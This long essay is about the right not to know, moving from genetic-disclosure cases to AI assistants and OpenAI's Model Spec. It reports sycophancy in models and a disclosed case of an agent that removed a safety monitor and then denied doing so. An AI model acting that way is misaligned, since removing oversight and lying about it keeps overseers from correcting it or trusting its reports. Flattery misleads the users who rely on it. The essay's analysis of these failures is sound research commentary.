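A patient usually can't refuse information without learning that there is some to refuse. Davies and Savulescu point out that a doctor can't ask about every possible disease, so if she asks whether a patient wants to know about one, he learns that she suspects it. Recruiting for research can have the same effect. The University of Pittsburgh ADRC's *To Know or Not to Know* explains that if researchers invite only people with amyloid in their brains or a gene that raises their risk to join an Alzheimer's trial, the invitation discloses that risk.

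One way to ask people whether they want to know, without hinting at bad news, is to ask everybody. In many countries, doctors offer screening for Down's syndrome in every pregnancy, so the offer reveals nothing about a particular pregnancy. Another way is to ask before testing, by listing what the test might find and letting the patient say what she would not want to hear.

But silence can then reveal the answer. Suppose a patient's symptoms have three possible causes, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. This table shows what she can infer if her doctor finds the cause but tells her nothing.

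| She refuses to hear about | Chance of C if the doctor says nothing |
|---|---|
| C only | 100% |
| B and C | 25% |
| A, B and C | 10% |

A patient who refuses more kinds of news can infer less from silence, but she also misses more useful news. Treatment can also reveal the diagnosis, since some advice makes sense only for people with a particular condition.

A patient could instead record her wishes in advance by category, such as treatable diseases, untreatable diseases and facts about family relationships. Some ethicists have suggested a register for such refusals. Teichman and colleagues note that people can't foresee everything they might want to exclude. Routine blood typing, for example, can reveal that a man isn't someone's biological father. Staff who know the secret may also reveal it by accident.

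Recorded wishes can go out of date too. Neuroscience News' *Want to Know Your Alzheimer's Risk?* describes a study of healthy volunteers in which 81% had said they were interested in their risk, but only 60% chose to learn it when researchers offered. The Council of Europe accepts that doctors may have grounds not to follow a patient's old treatment instructions if medicine has since advanced, and the same reasoning applies to information. If Lisa refused her result because nothing could slow Huntington's, an effective gene therapy would remove her reason. She could allow for this by recording the reason with her refusal, or by asking her doctors to contact her if a treatment became available.

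### Cancer genes in a test for something else

A laboratory that sequences a child's genome to explain his seizures can also check unrelated genes. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories always check 56 such genes, most of them linked to cancers or heart conditions that doctors can help prevent or treat. Laboratories were to report dangerous variants to the patient's doctor regardless of the patient's age or preferences, though anyone who objected could decline sequencing. The working group behind the recommendation, whose leaders included Robert Green of the REVEAL trials, argued that the duty to prevent harm outweighed concerns about autonomy.

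To exercise a right not to know, the parents would have had to give up the search for the cause of their son's seizures. The best argument for the rule is that the extra findings could save lives, including the life of a parent who carried the same variant. That is a reason to offer the findings, and perhaps to urge people to accept them, but it doesn't explain why nobody should ask whether they want them.

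After many geneticists objected, the college changed the rule in 2014 to let patients opt out before the analysis. The laboratory doesn't look at the extra genes of patients who opt out, so nobody has findings to withhold from them. The college later decided that patients should accept or refuse the whole list, because counselling them about each gene would be impractical. This also means that a lack of results can't suggest a particular disease. The list had grown to 84 genes by 2025, and patients can still opt out.

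### A daughter whom nobody told

In 2007 a British man shot and killed his wife. Two years later, while he was in hospital care after a manslaughter conviction, doctors diagnosed him with Huntington's disease (The Medical Republic, *When you have a serious hereditary disease*). He didn't want his daughters to know. One of them, whom the courts call ABC, was pregnant. She found out by accident after her baby was born, and later tested positive for the gene. She said she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known. She sued on the grounds that her father's doctors should have told her even against his wishes (Progress Educational Trust, *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*).

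The doctors couldn't ask ABC whether she wanted to know, because any question about Huntington's would have revealed her father's secret and her own risk. By staying silent, they kept his confidence but also made her decision for her.

In 2020 the High Court ruled that one of the NHS trusts, which had involved ABC in her father's family therapy, owed her a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his interest and the public's in medical confidentiality, but not a duty to tell her. ABC lost because a responsible body of medical opinion supported the decision not to tell her, and because the judge wasn't persuaded that she would have ended the pregnancy. The ruling doesn't bind higher courts. In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the UK Supreme Court limited doctors' liability towards relatives who witness a patient's death, but that case concerned a different kind of harm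 and didn't overrule the ABC decision.

### Iceland's carriers

Somewhat under 1% of Icelanders carry a mutation in the BRCA2 gene that greatly raises women's risk of breast and ovarian cancer and also raises men's risk of prostate cancer. The company deCODE genetics has studied so many Icelanders that it can identify most carriers, including some who never gave it a sample, by combining their relatives' DNA with family trees. Its founder, Kári Stefánsson, wanted to warn them, because carriers can have extra screening or preventive surgery. The authorities wouldn't let the company contact people who hadn't agreed to receive such results.

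Iceland is a party to the Oviedo Convention, but Article 10 doesn't settle the matter, since most carriers had never said whether they wanted to know. Writing only to carriers to ask them would have revealed that they had the mutation. Including some non-carriers would have helped only a little, because even with nine non-carriers for every carrier, each recipient would have had a 10% chance of carrying the mutation, more than ten times the average. To reveal nothing, the company would have had to write to carriers and non-carriers at the same rate, for example by writing to every adult.

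In 2018 deCODE opened a website where people could ask whether they carried the mutation, and tens of thousands did. People who don't want to know can choose not to ask, but others may not have heard of the website or got round to using it. In Thornton's Malawi experiment, even a tiny payment doubled the share of people who collected their HIV results, so not asking is weak evidence that someone has firmly decided against knowing.

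A 2023 deCODE study of about 58,000 Icelanders found that 4% carried a dangerous variant in one of the 73 genes on the American college's 2021 list. People with such a variant in BRCA2 lived about seven years less than non-carriers. The study didn't test how many of those years an earlier warning would have saved.

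## What AI assistants are told to disclose, and what they do

Like deCODE, an AI assistant can have information about people that they never asked for. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from large amounts of text. People tell these assistants about their health, money and marriages. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, reports that nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations concern life advice.

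### How an assistant comes to have bad news

Users often supply unwelcome information themselves in a document. A man might upload his blood test results to ask about his cholesterol when another result suggests kidney disease. In a long conversation, users can also supply the pieces of an unwelcome conclusion without putting them together. A woman might ask for help with a household budget that includes hotel bills she can't explain, and later ask how to cope with her husband's late nights at work. Many assistants also keep details from past conversations, so she could mention the two things months apart.

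An assistant can also infer things nobody has told it. Suppose a user asks for help drawing a family tree and lists everyone's blood group. If both her parents are type O and she is type A, at least one of them is almost certainly not her biological parent.

Most inferences are far less certain. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's older users have early dementia, and that a certain change in writing style appears in 80% of them and in 10% of the others. Among 1,000 older users, the change would appear in 16 people with dementia and 98 without it, so a user whose writing had changed would have only a 14% chance of having dementia (16 / 114).

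### OpenAI's rules against lying and withholding

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a detailed set of published rules for how the company's models should behave. Under the version dated 27 October 2025, a model should by default avoid lying by commission or by omission. It lies by commission if it intentionally makes an untrue statement, and by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth".

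The word "deliberately" could exempt many omissions. A model that explains the man's cholesterol but doesn't mention his kidney result may not have withheld it on purpose. Some of OpenAI's models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and if that reasoning mentions kidney disease but the answer doesn't, the omission looks deliberate. But users see at most a summary of the reasoning. "Materially" is also ambiguous, because the kidney result would greatly change the man's understanding of his health but not of his cholesterol, which is what he asked about.

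OpenAI also wants models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially about anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". If "knowledge" includes what a model has learned about the user, the model should mention the kidney result. But the word may refer only to how much the model knows about a subject, in which case the model just has to admit the limits of its expertise. OpenAI's example concerns the possible side effects of a model's advice or actions, which is closer to the second reading.

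The rules also forbid white lies, even those meant to make someone feel better. That is a stricter standard than many people in Levine's studies applied.

Users can override these defaults, but only explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness shouldn't "quietly drift", and that requiring an instruction keeps any change visible. A patient asking for help with her diet can opt out by saying she wants to hear nothing about her prognosis, but not by merely sounding frightened. The World Medical Association's rule for doctors also requires an explicit request.

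Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override the defaults too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4, so the chatbot tells a user that it isn't sure. Similarly, a clinic could instruct its assistant to leave abnormal results for a doctor to explain, and patients might never see the instruction. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies.

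A model can give away a secret by refusing to answer, just as a doctor can by staying silent. OpenAI therefore lets a model answer as if it didn't know, and even lie outright to a user who keeps probing. This exception is for protecting information such as confidential instructions and weapon recipes. It doesn't allow a model to decide on its own to hide bad news from a user.

### The user who cheated

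OpenAI illustrates its ban on white lies with the example of a user who has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model should express sympathy, tell him that it can't predict her response, and offer to talk about how people rebuild trust. It should not tell him that she surely will forgive him if he is truly sorry.

This case is easy because the model has no bad news to volunteer. Suppose instead that the user had earlier asked for help replying to messages from his girlfriend, and the messages he pasted in suggest she is about to move out. That would bear directly on his question, so deliberately leaving it out looks like a lie by omission. But if he had asked only for help writing an apology, it is much less clear whether the model should bring it up. The messages might also have an innocent explanation.

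Or suppose the affair has exposed him to an infection that he could pass on to her. He may not have thought of this risk, and knowing about it would be useful to both of them, but it has nothing to do with forgiveness. The approved reply doesn't mention it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a model should, may or shouldn't raise it.

Two other examples in the Spec support opposite approaches. In one, a user asks what the model thinks of a haiku that breaks the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects a reply that only praises the poem and approves one that also mentions the syllables and adds that modern haiku can ignore the rule. So a model that gives an opinion should include the unflattering part. In the other example, a user asks about their changing feelings for someone, and OpenAI rejects a reply that says just asking the question shows things are over. There the model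 should help the user think and leave the conclusion to them.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also covers how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer. But a model shouldn't take a side just because it expects the user to like that.

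Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes at length the passage that comes closest to covering volunteered information. In it, OpenAI asks models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or "overlooked consequences". If someone is about to send an angry email that he may regret, the model can raise this "when appropriate", but it shouldn't treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as his decision. The model is allowed to speak up but not required to. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, which is also a fair criticism of the cheating example.

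### How far models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how closely six of the models follow it, using 596 short test conversations that covered 225 of the Spec's clauses. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

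| Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe report that the newer models also did better on honesty and transparency. In almost every main section of the Spec, GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, with a gap of at least 10 percentage points. The older models scored lower partly because OpenAI trained them before it wrote some of the rules. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since a trivial lapse counts as much as a grave one.

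The scores are a poor guide to how models handle unwelcome information. With fewer than three conversations per clause, the test can easily miss a common failure. A model that withholds bad news one time in five would still pass two such tests 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The conversations are also short and simple, whereas an assistant is most likely to come across bad news in a long document or history. The grader also gave its highest marks to its own replies. Those replies may have been the best, but a grader is also likely to miss omissions that it tends to make itself.

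*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers, also using the developers' own models as judges. It argues that a model should at least follow its developer's rules when judged by that developer's own model. It still found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The real gaps may be larger if the judges share the models' blind spots.

Models can also fail in ways that test conversations don't capture. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks, had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

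### Why users' approval can teach flattery

One of the reasons OpenAI gives for the gap between its rules and its models' behaviour is that training can accidentally teach a model to break the rules. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is an example. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's replies, train a second program to predict which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the model to write more replies like those.

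Suppose people choose praise over honest criticism in 55% of comparisons. In a standard version of this method, training multiplies the odds that the model will praise by

(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β),

where a smaller β lets training move the model further from its original behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model used to praise people half the time, it will end up praising them 88% of the time. People's preference for praise was slight, but the model's habit is strong.

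User approval is even worse at catching omissions, because users can't mark a model down for leaving out something they don't know about. The man with the kidney result might give his assistant a thumbs-up for explaining his cholesterol clearly, then find out months later that it left that result out.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compares OpenAI's second, longer account of the episode to a good report on a service failure. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. But the update included other changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the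 flattery came from that reward.

The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy at the time, but OpenAI admitted that it had no specific pre-release test for it. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with the kidney result, though only if the man eventually finds out and connects it with the conversation.

Other companies' models flatter people too. In 2026 Anthropic, quoted by Willison, reported sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rates were lower for the other kinds of personal guidance it studied.

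### What flattery does to people in a conflict

People who ask for relationship advice usually give only one side of the story. Guyot reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge their assistants can inflame conflicts by giving advice that is too categorical.

The computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how flattering replies affect people in this position. They randomly assigned people to receive replies that either took their side or were more likely to disagree. In one experiment, each person discussed a real conflict from their life with a chatbot. The people who got flattering replies came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

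This is good evidence that flattery changed people's judgement. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions soon after the conversation, not whether they later repaired the relationship. Some participants may also have been right about the conflict, in which case apologising wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

People who catch someone lying to be kind believe that person less afterwards, but Cheng's participants probably didn't realise that the model was flattering them. If users rate flattering replies more highly, a developer who trains on those ratings will get a model that flatters more.

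### How to test for missing bad news

Tests of flattery don't measure how often a model leaves out an unwelcome fact. To measure that in health, researchers could ask a model about the man's cholesterol using two versions of his blood results. One version would include a result suggesting kidney disease, and the other a result suggesting that an old kidney problem has cleared up. If the model mentioned the good news 70% of the time and the bad news 40% of the time, a general habit of answering only the question asked couldn't explain the difference.

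A model can also mention bad news but soften it until the user misses the point. Researchers could check for this by asking some doctors to read the full results and others to read only the model's summary. If the first group put the chance of kidney disease at 60% and the second at 30%, the summary would be misleading.

A good test of AI disclosure would also penalise needless alarm. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood test so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. A healthy person who has 20 independent tests therefore has about a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95²⁰). A model that mentioned every such result would never leave out bad news, but it would worry most healthy people who had 20 tests and asked only about their cholesterol.

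## When an AI should volunteer an unwelcome truth

Researchers in the REVEAL trials screened their volunteers, who had agreed to hear the news. An AI assistant that notices something alarming in a user's blood test hasn't screened the user or got their agreement to hear bad news, but it may be the only one ever to mention the result. The evidence about people who deliver bad news therefore needs adjusting before it can guide an AI.

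### How an AI differs from a human teller

An AI may be wrong about what a result means. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the blood counts of 100 patients at a Chinese hospital, all with a blood disorder. GPT-5's leading diagnosis was right for 93 patients when the prompt included the doctor's initial suspicion, but for only 79 when it didn't. The other two models' accuracy fell by 15 and 17 percentage points. A user who uploads a report for some other reason usually won't supply a doctor's suspicion. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study also can't show how often a model would alarm a healthy person, because it excluded patients with normal counts.

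An AI health tool can understate or overstate how urgent a case is. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, lets users upload laboratory results and ask what they mean, according to Mount Sinai, the hospital group whose researchers tested it. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overrated that of 65% of non-urgent cases. A partial replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes some of these failures to the exam-style format of the questions.

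A model's stated confidence doesn't help much in judging whether it is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including all 23 times they missed an emergency. An assistant therefore has good reason to hold back a diagnosis, but much less to hold back a number printed on the page.

An AI also may not know what the user already knows. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, describes users who leave out important context and ask leading questions. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut half of the user's last message from 50 conversations and tested four models. They answered confidently without pointing out the gap in 6% to 28% of cases, depending on the model. The rates also depended on which AI judged the answers.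 This is only a weak reason to withhold an abnormal result, because a user who has already discussed it with her doctor loses only a few seconds by hearing it again. Repeating a grim prognosis to someone who is trying to enjoy her weekend could do more harm.

A counsellor can call a week later, but an assistant usually has to wait for the user to come back. It could make up for this by saying when to have a follow-up and what to monitor, but *WHBench* (2026), a test of 22 models on women's health, found that models often gave a main recommendation and left these details out. The lack of follow-up is a reason to hold back news that can only frighten, but when a disease is treatable, it matters more whether anyone else will tell the user. Some users may have no doctor to do that. In a survey reported by HealthDay (2026), 27% of people who had recently used AI for health information said they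 didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they couldn't.

A single model also speaks to a great many people. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 20% had used chatbots to understand laboratory results and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. A doctor who is too quick or too slow to alarm people affects her own patients, but a model with the same habit would affect millions. At that scale a developer is choosing a policy, though scale doesn't favour either speaking or silence. Jensen and colleagues found that people who accept particular lies still prefer honesty as a policy.

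It is unclear whether people trust an AI more or less than a clinician. In Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, 65% of people who got health information from clinicians called it very or extremely accurate, compared with 18% for chatbots, according to Healthcare Dive. But when 300 people read medical answers without knowing who wrote them, they couldn't reliably tell AI answers from doctors' and rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers (*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*). A false alarm does more harm when people trust the AI too much, and they can more easily ignore a true warning if they trust it too little. An assistant can reduce both problems by pointing to the line in the report that prompted the warning, so that the user or her doctor can check it. Sending people to a doctor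 would also fit public opinion. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that Americans largely don't want AI to work in medicine without human oversight.

### Tell, stay silent or let the user decide

One view is that an assistant should disclose bad news by default, because withholding it means deciding for the user what she can bear. People in Lupoli and colleagues' studies of paternalistic lies resented having that decided for them. A user who learns that her assistant sometimes withholds bad news also can't be reassured when it mentions none, much like a patient of Caplin and Leahy's kindly doctor.

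Models already withhold information from patients who ask for it. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared how five models answered the same clinical questions from a doctor and from a patient, and all five shared more with the doctor. One gave the doctor, but not the patient, a schedule for coming off benzodiazepines, sedatives that are dangerous to stop suddenly. When safety training conflicted with clinical need, models were 13.1 percentage points less likely to mention a critical action to a patient than to a doctor.

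Defenders of silence can answer that people often admire those who shield them. *Are liars ethical?* found that people rated those who lied to help others as more moral than those who told the truth. But people consult an assistant mainly for information, and Levine and Schweitzer found that even kind lies reduce trust in what the liar says.

A more serious worry is that an assistant free to raise anything could push its own opinions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) examined replies in which models argued one-sidedly against the way a user was leaning. Five of the six models mentioned that they held a view of their own in only 0% to 11% of these replies. The sixth, a Sonnet model, mentioned it in 43%, so the others could presumably learn to do so as well.

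Forethought's research note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes a way for an assistant to volunteer information without manipulating people, though it calls its conclusions "very tentative". The assistant should first help with what the user asked, then raise anything else openly, for example with "One thing that I'll flag separately". In one example, a US Senate aide asks which bills are likely to pass and to play well with voters. The ideal reply recommends some, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that fits neither aim but could matter enormously. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini raised such points less often or less directly than the note recommends.

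Forethought would have an assistant speak up more readily when the stakes are high and the user seems receptive. One test is whether the user would thank the assistant, now or later. But the people who most need a warning may be the least receptive, such as a man who keeps explaining away his chest pain. Abi-Esber and colleagues also showed that people underestimate how much others want useful criticism, and a model trained on human judgements could pick up the same error. Forethought can reply that the man may be grateful later, and that high stakes can justify annoying him now. The examples in Forethought's note mostly concern how people make decisions and whether they consider society's interests, so applying its advice to a person's own bad news goes further than the note does.

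In an essay for Nautilus, Christina Leuker and Wouter van den Bos of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development start from the premise that ignorance can be valuable. They argue that AI makes it harder for people to control what they know, because it can draw conclusions that seem to have little to do with the data. A person who declines a genetic test knows roughly what it would reveal, but may not expect a program to infer her personality from a few Facebook "likes".

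Leuker and van den Bos consider banning certain inferences, but warn that programs can get round a ban. A program barred from using a person's gender could guess it from her car and favourite music. They think not collecting the data at all could be more effective, and they want individuals to take back control of their data so that each can decide what to know.

Much of their essay concerns what companies and courts learn about people, not what an assistant tells its own user. One objection to applying their view here is that a user can't ask about a treatable disease she doesn't know she has. Another is that she has already handed over the document, so it is too late to avoid collecting the data. A narrower version of their view avoids both objections. An assistant could mention what is plainly in the document but not look for signs of dementia in the user's writing style unless she invites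 it to. It would then have no finding to hide, like a laboratory that doesn't analyse the extra genes of patients who opt out. The line isn't always clear, because anyone who reads the hotel bills in a household budget may suspect an affair without looking for one.

A third approach is to let each user decide what kinds of bad news the AI should volunteer. Teichman and colleagues suggest that AI could give institutions new ways to deal with people's preferences not to know. For example, an assistant could read a genetic report and pass on only the treatable risks, so that no relative or doctor would have to keep the rest secret.

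A user who sets such a rule doesn't know exactly what she is giving up. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy in other ways. For an assistant, that would presumably mean that the developer explains what the rule covers and makes it easy to change. In the study by Ho and colleagues, people's general attitudes to the truth didn't predict their choices, so an assistant should ask about particular kinds of news, preferably when the user uploads a document. It still needs a default for users who don't answer.

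### Five questions to ask before speaking

Five questions could supply that default. They are an inference from the evidence, and nobody has tested them as a policy.

1. How sure is the AI? It should separate what it can read from what it has concluded, and remember that the user may already know.
2. Can the user act on it? *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, looks for a similar quality when it counts facts that users didn't ask for but need for a decision.
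3. How soon would she have to act? If nothing is lost by waiting, the assistant can ask first or choose a better moment. In one of Levine's experiments, described by Chicago Booth Review, just under 23% of people thought a manager could lie to an employee about a coming layoff, but 52% did if the employee was getting married the next day.
4. Who else is affected? A partner's risk of infection is a reason to speak. But a blood group that reveals a mother's old affair affects her too, and that is a reason for care.
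5. What has the user shown about wanting to know? A clear refusal should count for a lot, and a direct question should rule out silence. A nervous tone is much weaker evidence.

How sure an AI needs to be depends on what the user could do with the news. Suppose that a warning is worth 50 points to someone who is ill and costs a healthy person 2 points in worry and needless tests. If *p* is the chance that she is ill, warning her does more good than harm on average when

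50*p* > 2(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above about 4%. If early treatment were worth only 2 points, *p* would have to be above 50%. If there were no treatment and the news cost an ill person 10 points, no degree of certainty would justify volunteering it on these grounds, though she might still want to know.

An assistant should therefore volunteer serious news without first asking whether the user wants to hear it when she can act on it and delay would be harmful. It should ask first when she can act but there is time, or when the bad news is mostly the assistant's own opinion. When she can do nothing with the news, it should not bring the subject up, but should answer honestly if she does.

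A developer could test this by randomly assigning people who upload laboratory results to an assistant that follows these rules or to one that answers only the question asked. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group with serious results saw a doctor, how many healthy people had needless tests, and how anxious people were.

Three cases show how to apply the questions. A woman uploads a blood test to ask about her iron, and her white-cell count is ten times the normal maximum. A woman with advanced pancreatic cancer asks for help planning a trip a year from now. A man asks an assistant to proofread his business plan for a café, and the plan is weak.

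| | Blood test | Trip | Business plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure? | Of the number, very; of the cause, less so | Not sure how long she will live | Sure of the sums, less sure of the market |
| Can the user act? | Yes, by seeing a doctor | Partly, by booking flexibly or going sooner | Yes, by revising the plan |
| How soon? | Perhaps within days | Before she pays | Before he borrows money |
| Who else is affected? | Mainly her family | Anyone travelling with her | The bank and anyone who guarantees the loan |
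| What has the user shown? | She shared the whole report | She mentioned her illness but didn't ask about her outlook | He asked only for proofreading |

### The blood test

The assistant should tell her about the white-cell count immediately, before it discusses her iron, because it can't tell how long she has to act. Among the patients Ye and colleagues studied, 12 had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which often needs no treatment for years, but two had a form of acute leukaemia that can kill within days.

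She needs to know that the count is far above the range printed on the report, that some causes need urgent treatment, and that she should speak to a doctor today unless hers is already dealing with it. The assistant should also tell her which symptoms mean going straight to hospital. It needn't lead with a diagnosis, because she doesn't need one in order to act and it is the part the assistant is most likely to get wrong. In Lipnowski and Mathevet's model, too, a recommendation can be enough. If she asks what the cause might be, the assistant should tell her that leukaemia is a serious possibility.

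Asking whether she wants to hear about another result would waste time and reveal that something is wrong. The assistant could avoid this by asking everyone, before reading a report, whether to check all of it. But if she had said no, perhaps to save time, she probably wouldn't have had leukaemia in mind. A developer could tell users in advance that a refusal doesn't cover emergencies.

If the count were just above the normal range, the assistant could say much less, suggesting in one sentence that she mention it at her next appointment.

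### The trip

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a test question about a similar patient. He is 63, has advanced pancreatic cancer with a median life expectancy of four to five months, and talks cheerfully of beating it by Christmas. A new scan shows the cancer is progressing rapidly. The possible answers include holding back some details to preserve hope and telling him everything immediately. A doctor using the SPIKES method would first ask him how much he wants to know.

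The woman planning a trip may already understand her prognosis, and the assistant can't know that she won't be able to go. If half of the surviving patients like her died every five months, about 19% would still be alive after a year (0.5^(12/5)), though not all of them would be fit to travel. Looking forward to the trip might do her good even if she never takes it.

The assistant should help her plan it. It can recommend refundable bookings and insurance that covers her illness, and suggest that she talk to her oncologist before paying. Anyone having cancer treatment could use that advice, so it reveals little about her chances. Asking "Would you like to know how long you are likely to live?" would reveal much more. It is better to ask what her doctors have said about travelling, because she can then say she knows the odds, ask about them or change the subject.

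However, this gentle approach may mean she misses the trip altogether, if she could travel next month but not next year and nobody tells her. So the assistant should also ask whether she could go sooner. She might guess why, but she can use the hint or ignore it. If she asks for the reason, the assistant should say that her health may get worse over the year. If she asks whether she will be well enough to go, it should answer honestly and say how uncertain the answer is.

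### The business plan

Suppose the café plan forecasts a profit of £20,000 a year, but the forecast leaves out the rent of £3,000 a month mentioned elsewhere in the document. With the rent included, the café would lose £16,000 a year. The assistant also suspects that the street already has too many cafés.

The assistant should finish the proofreading and then point out the missing rent, even though he didn't ask. The mistake is certain and easy to check, and he can correct it before the bank sees it. The assistant's doubts about the street are only a judgement, and he may know the area much better, so it makes sense to ask whether he would like comments on the plan itself. The question doesn't reveal these doubts if the assistant asks it about every business plan. Even if he guesses that it has doubts, he loses far less than the cancer patient would by guessing her prognosis.

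If he wants comments, the assistant should keep them to the café. Kluger and DeNisi's theory implies that remarks about whether he is cut out to run a business would distract him from fixing the plan. If he doesn't want comments, the assistant should drop the subject, since he is entitled to risk his own money. But if he asks it to leave the rent out of the forecast so that the bank will lend to him, the assistant should refuse, because he is asking for help misleading the bank, which goes beyond declining advice.
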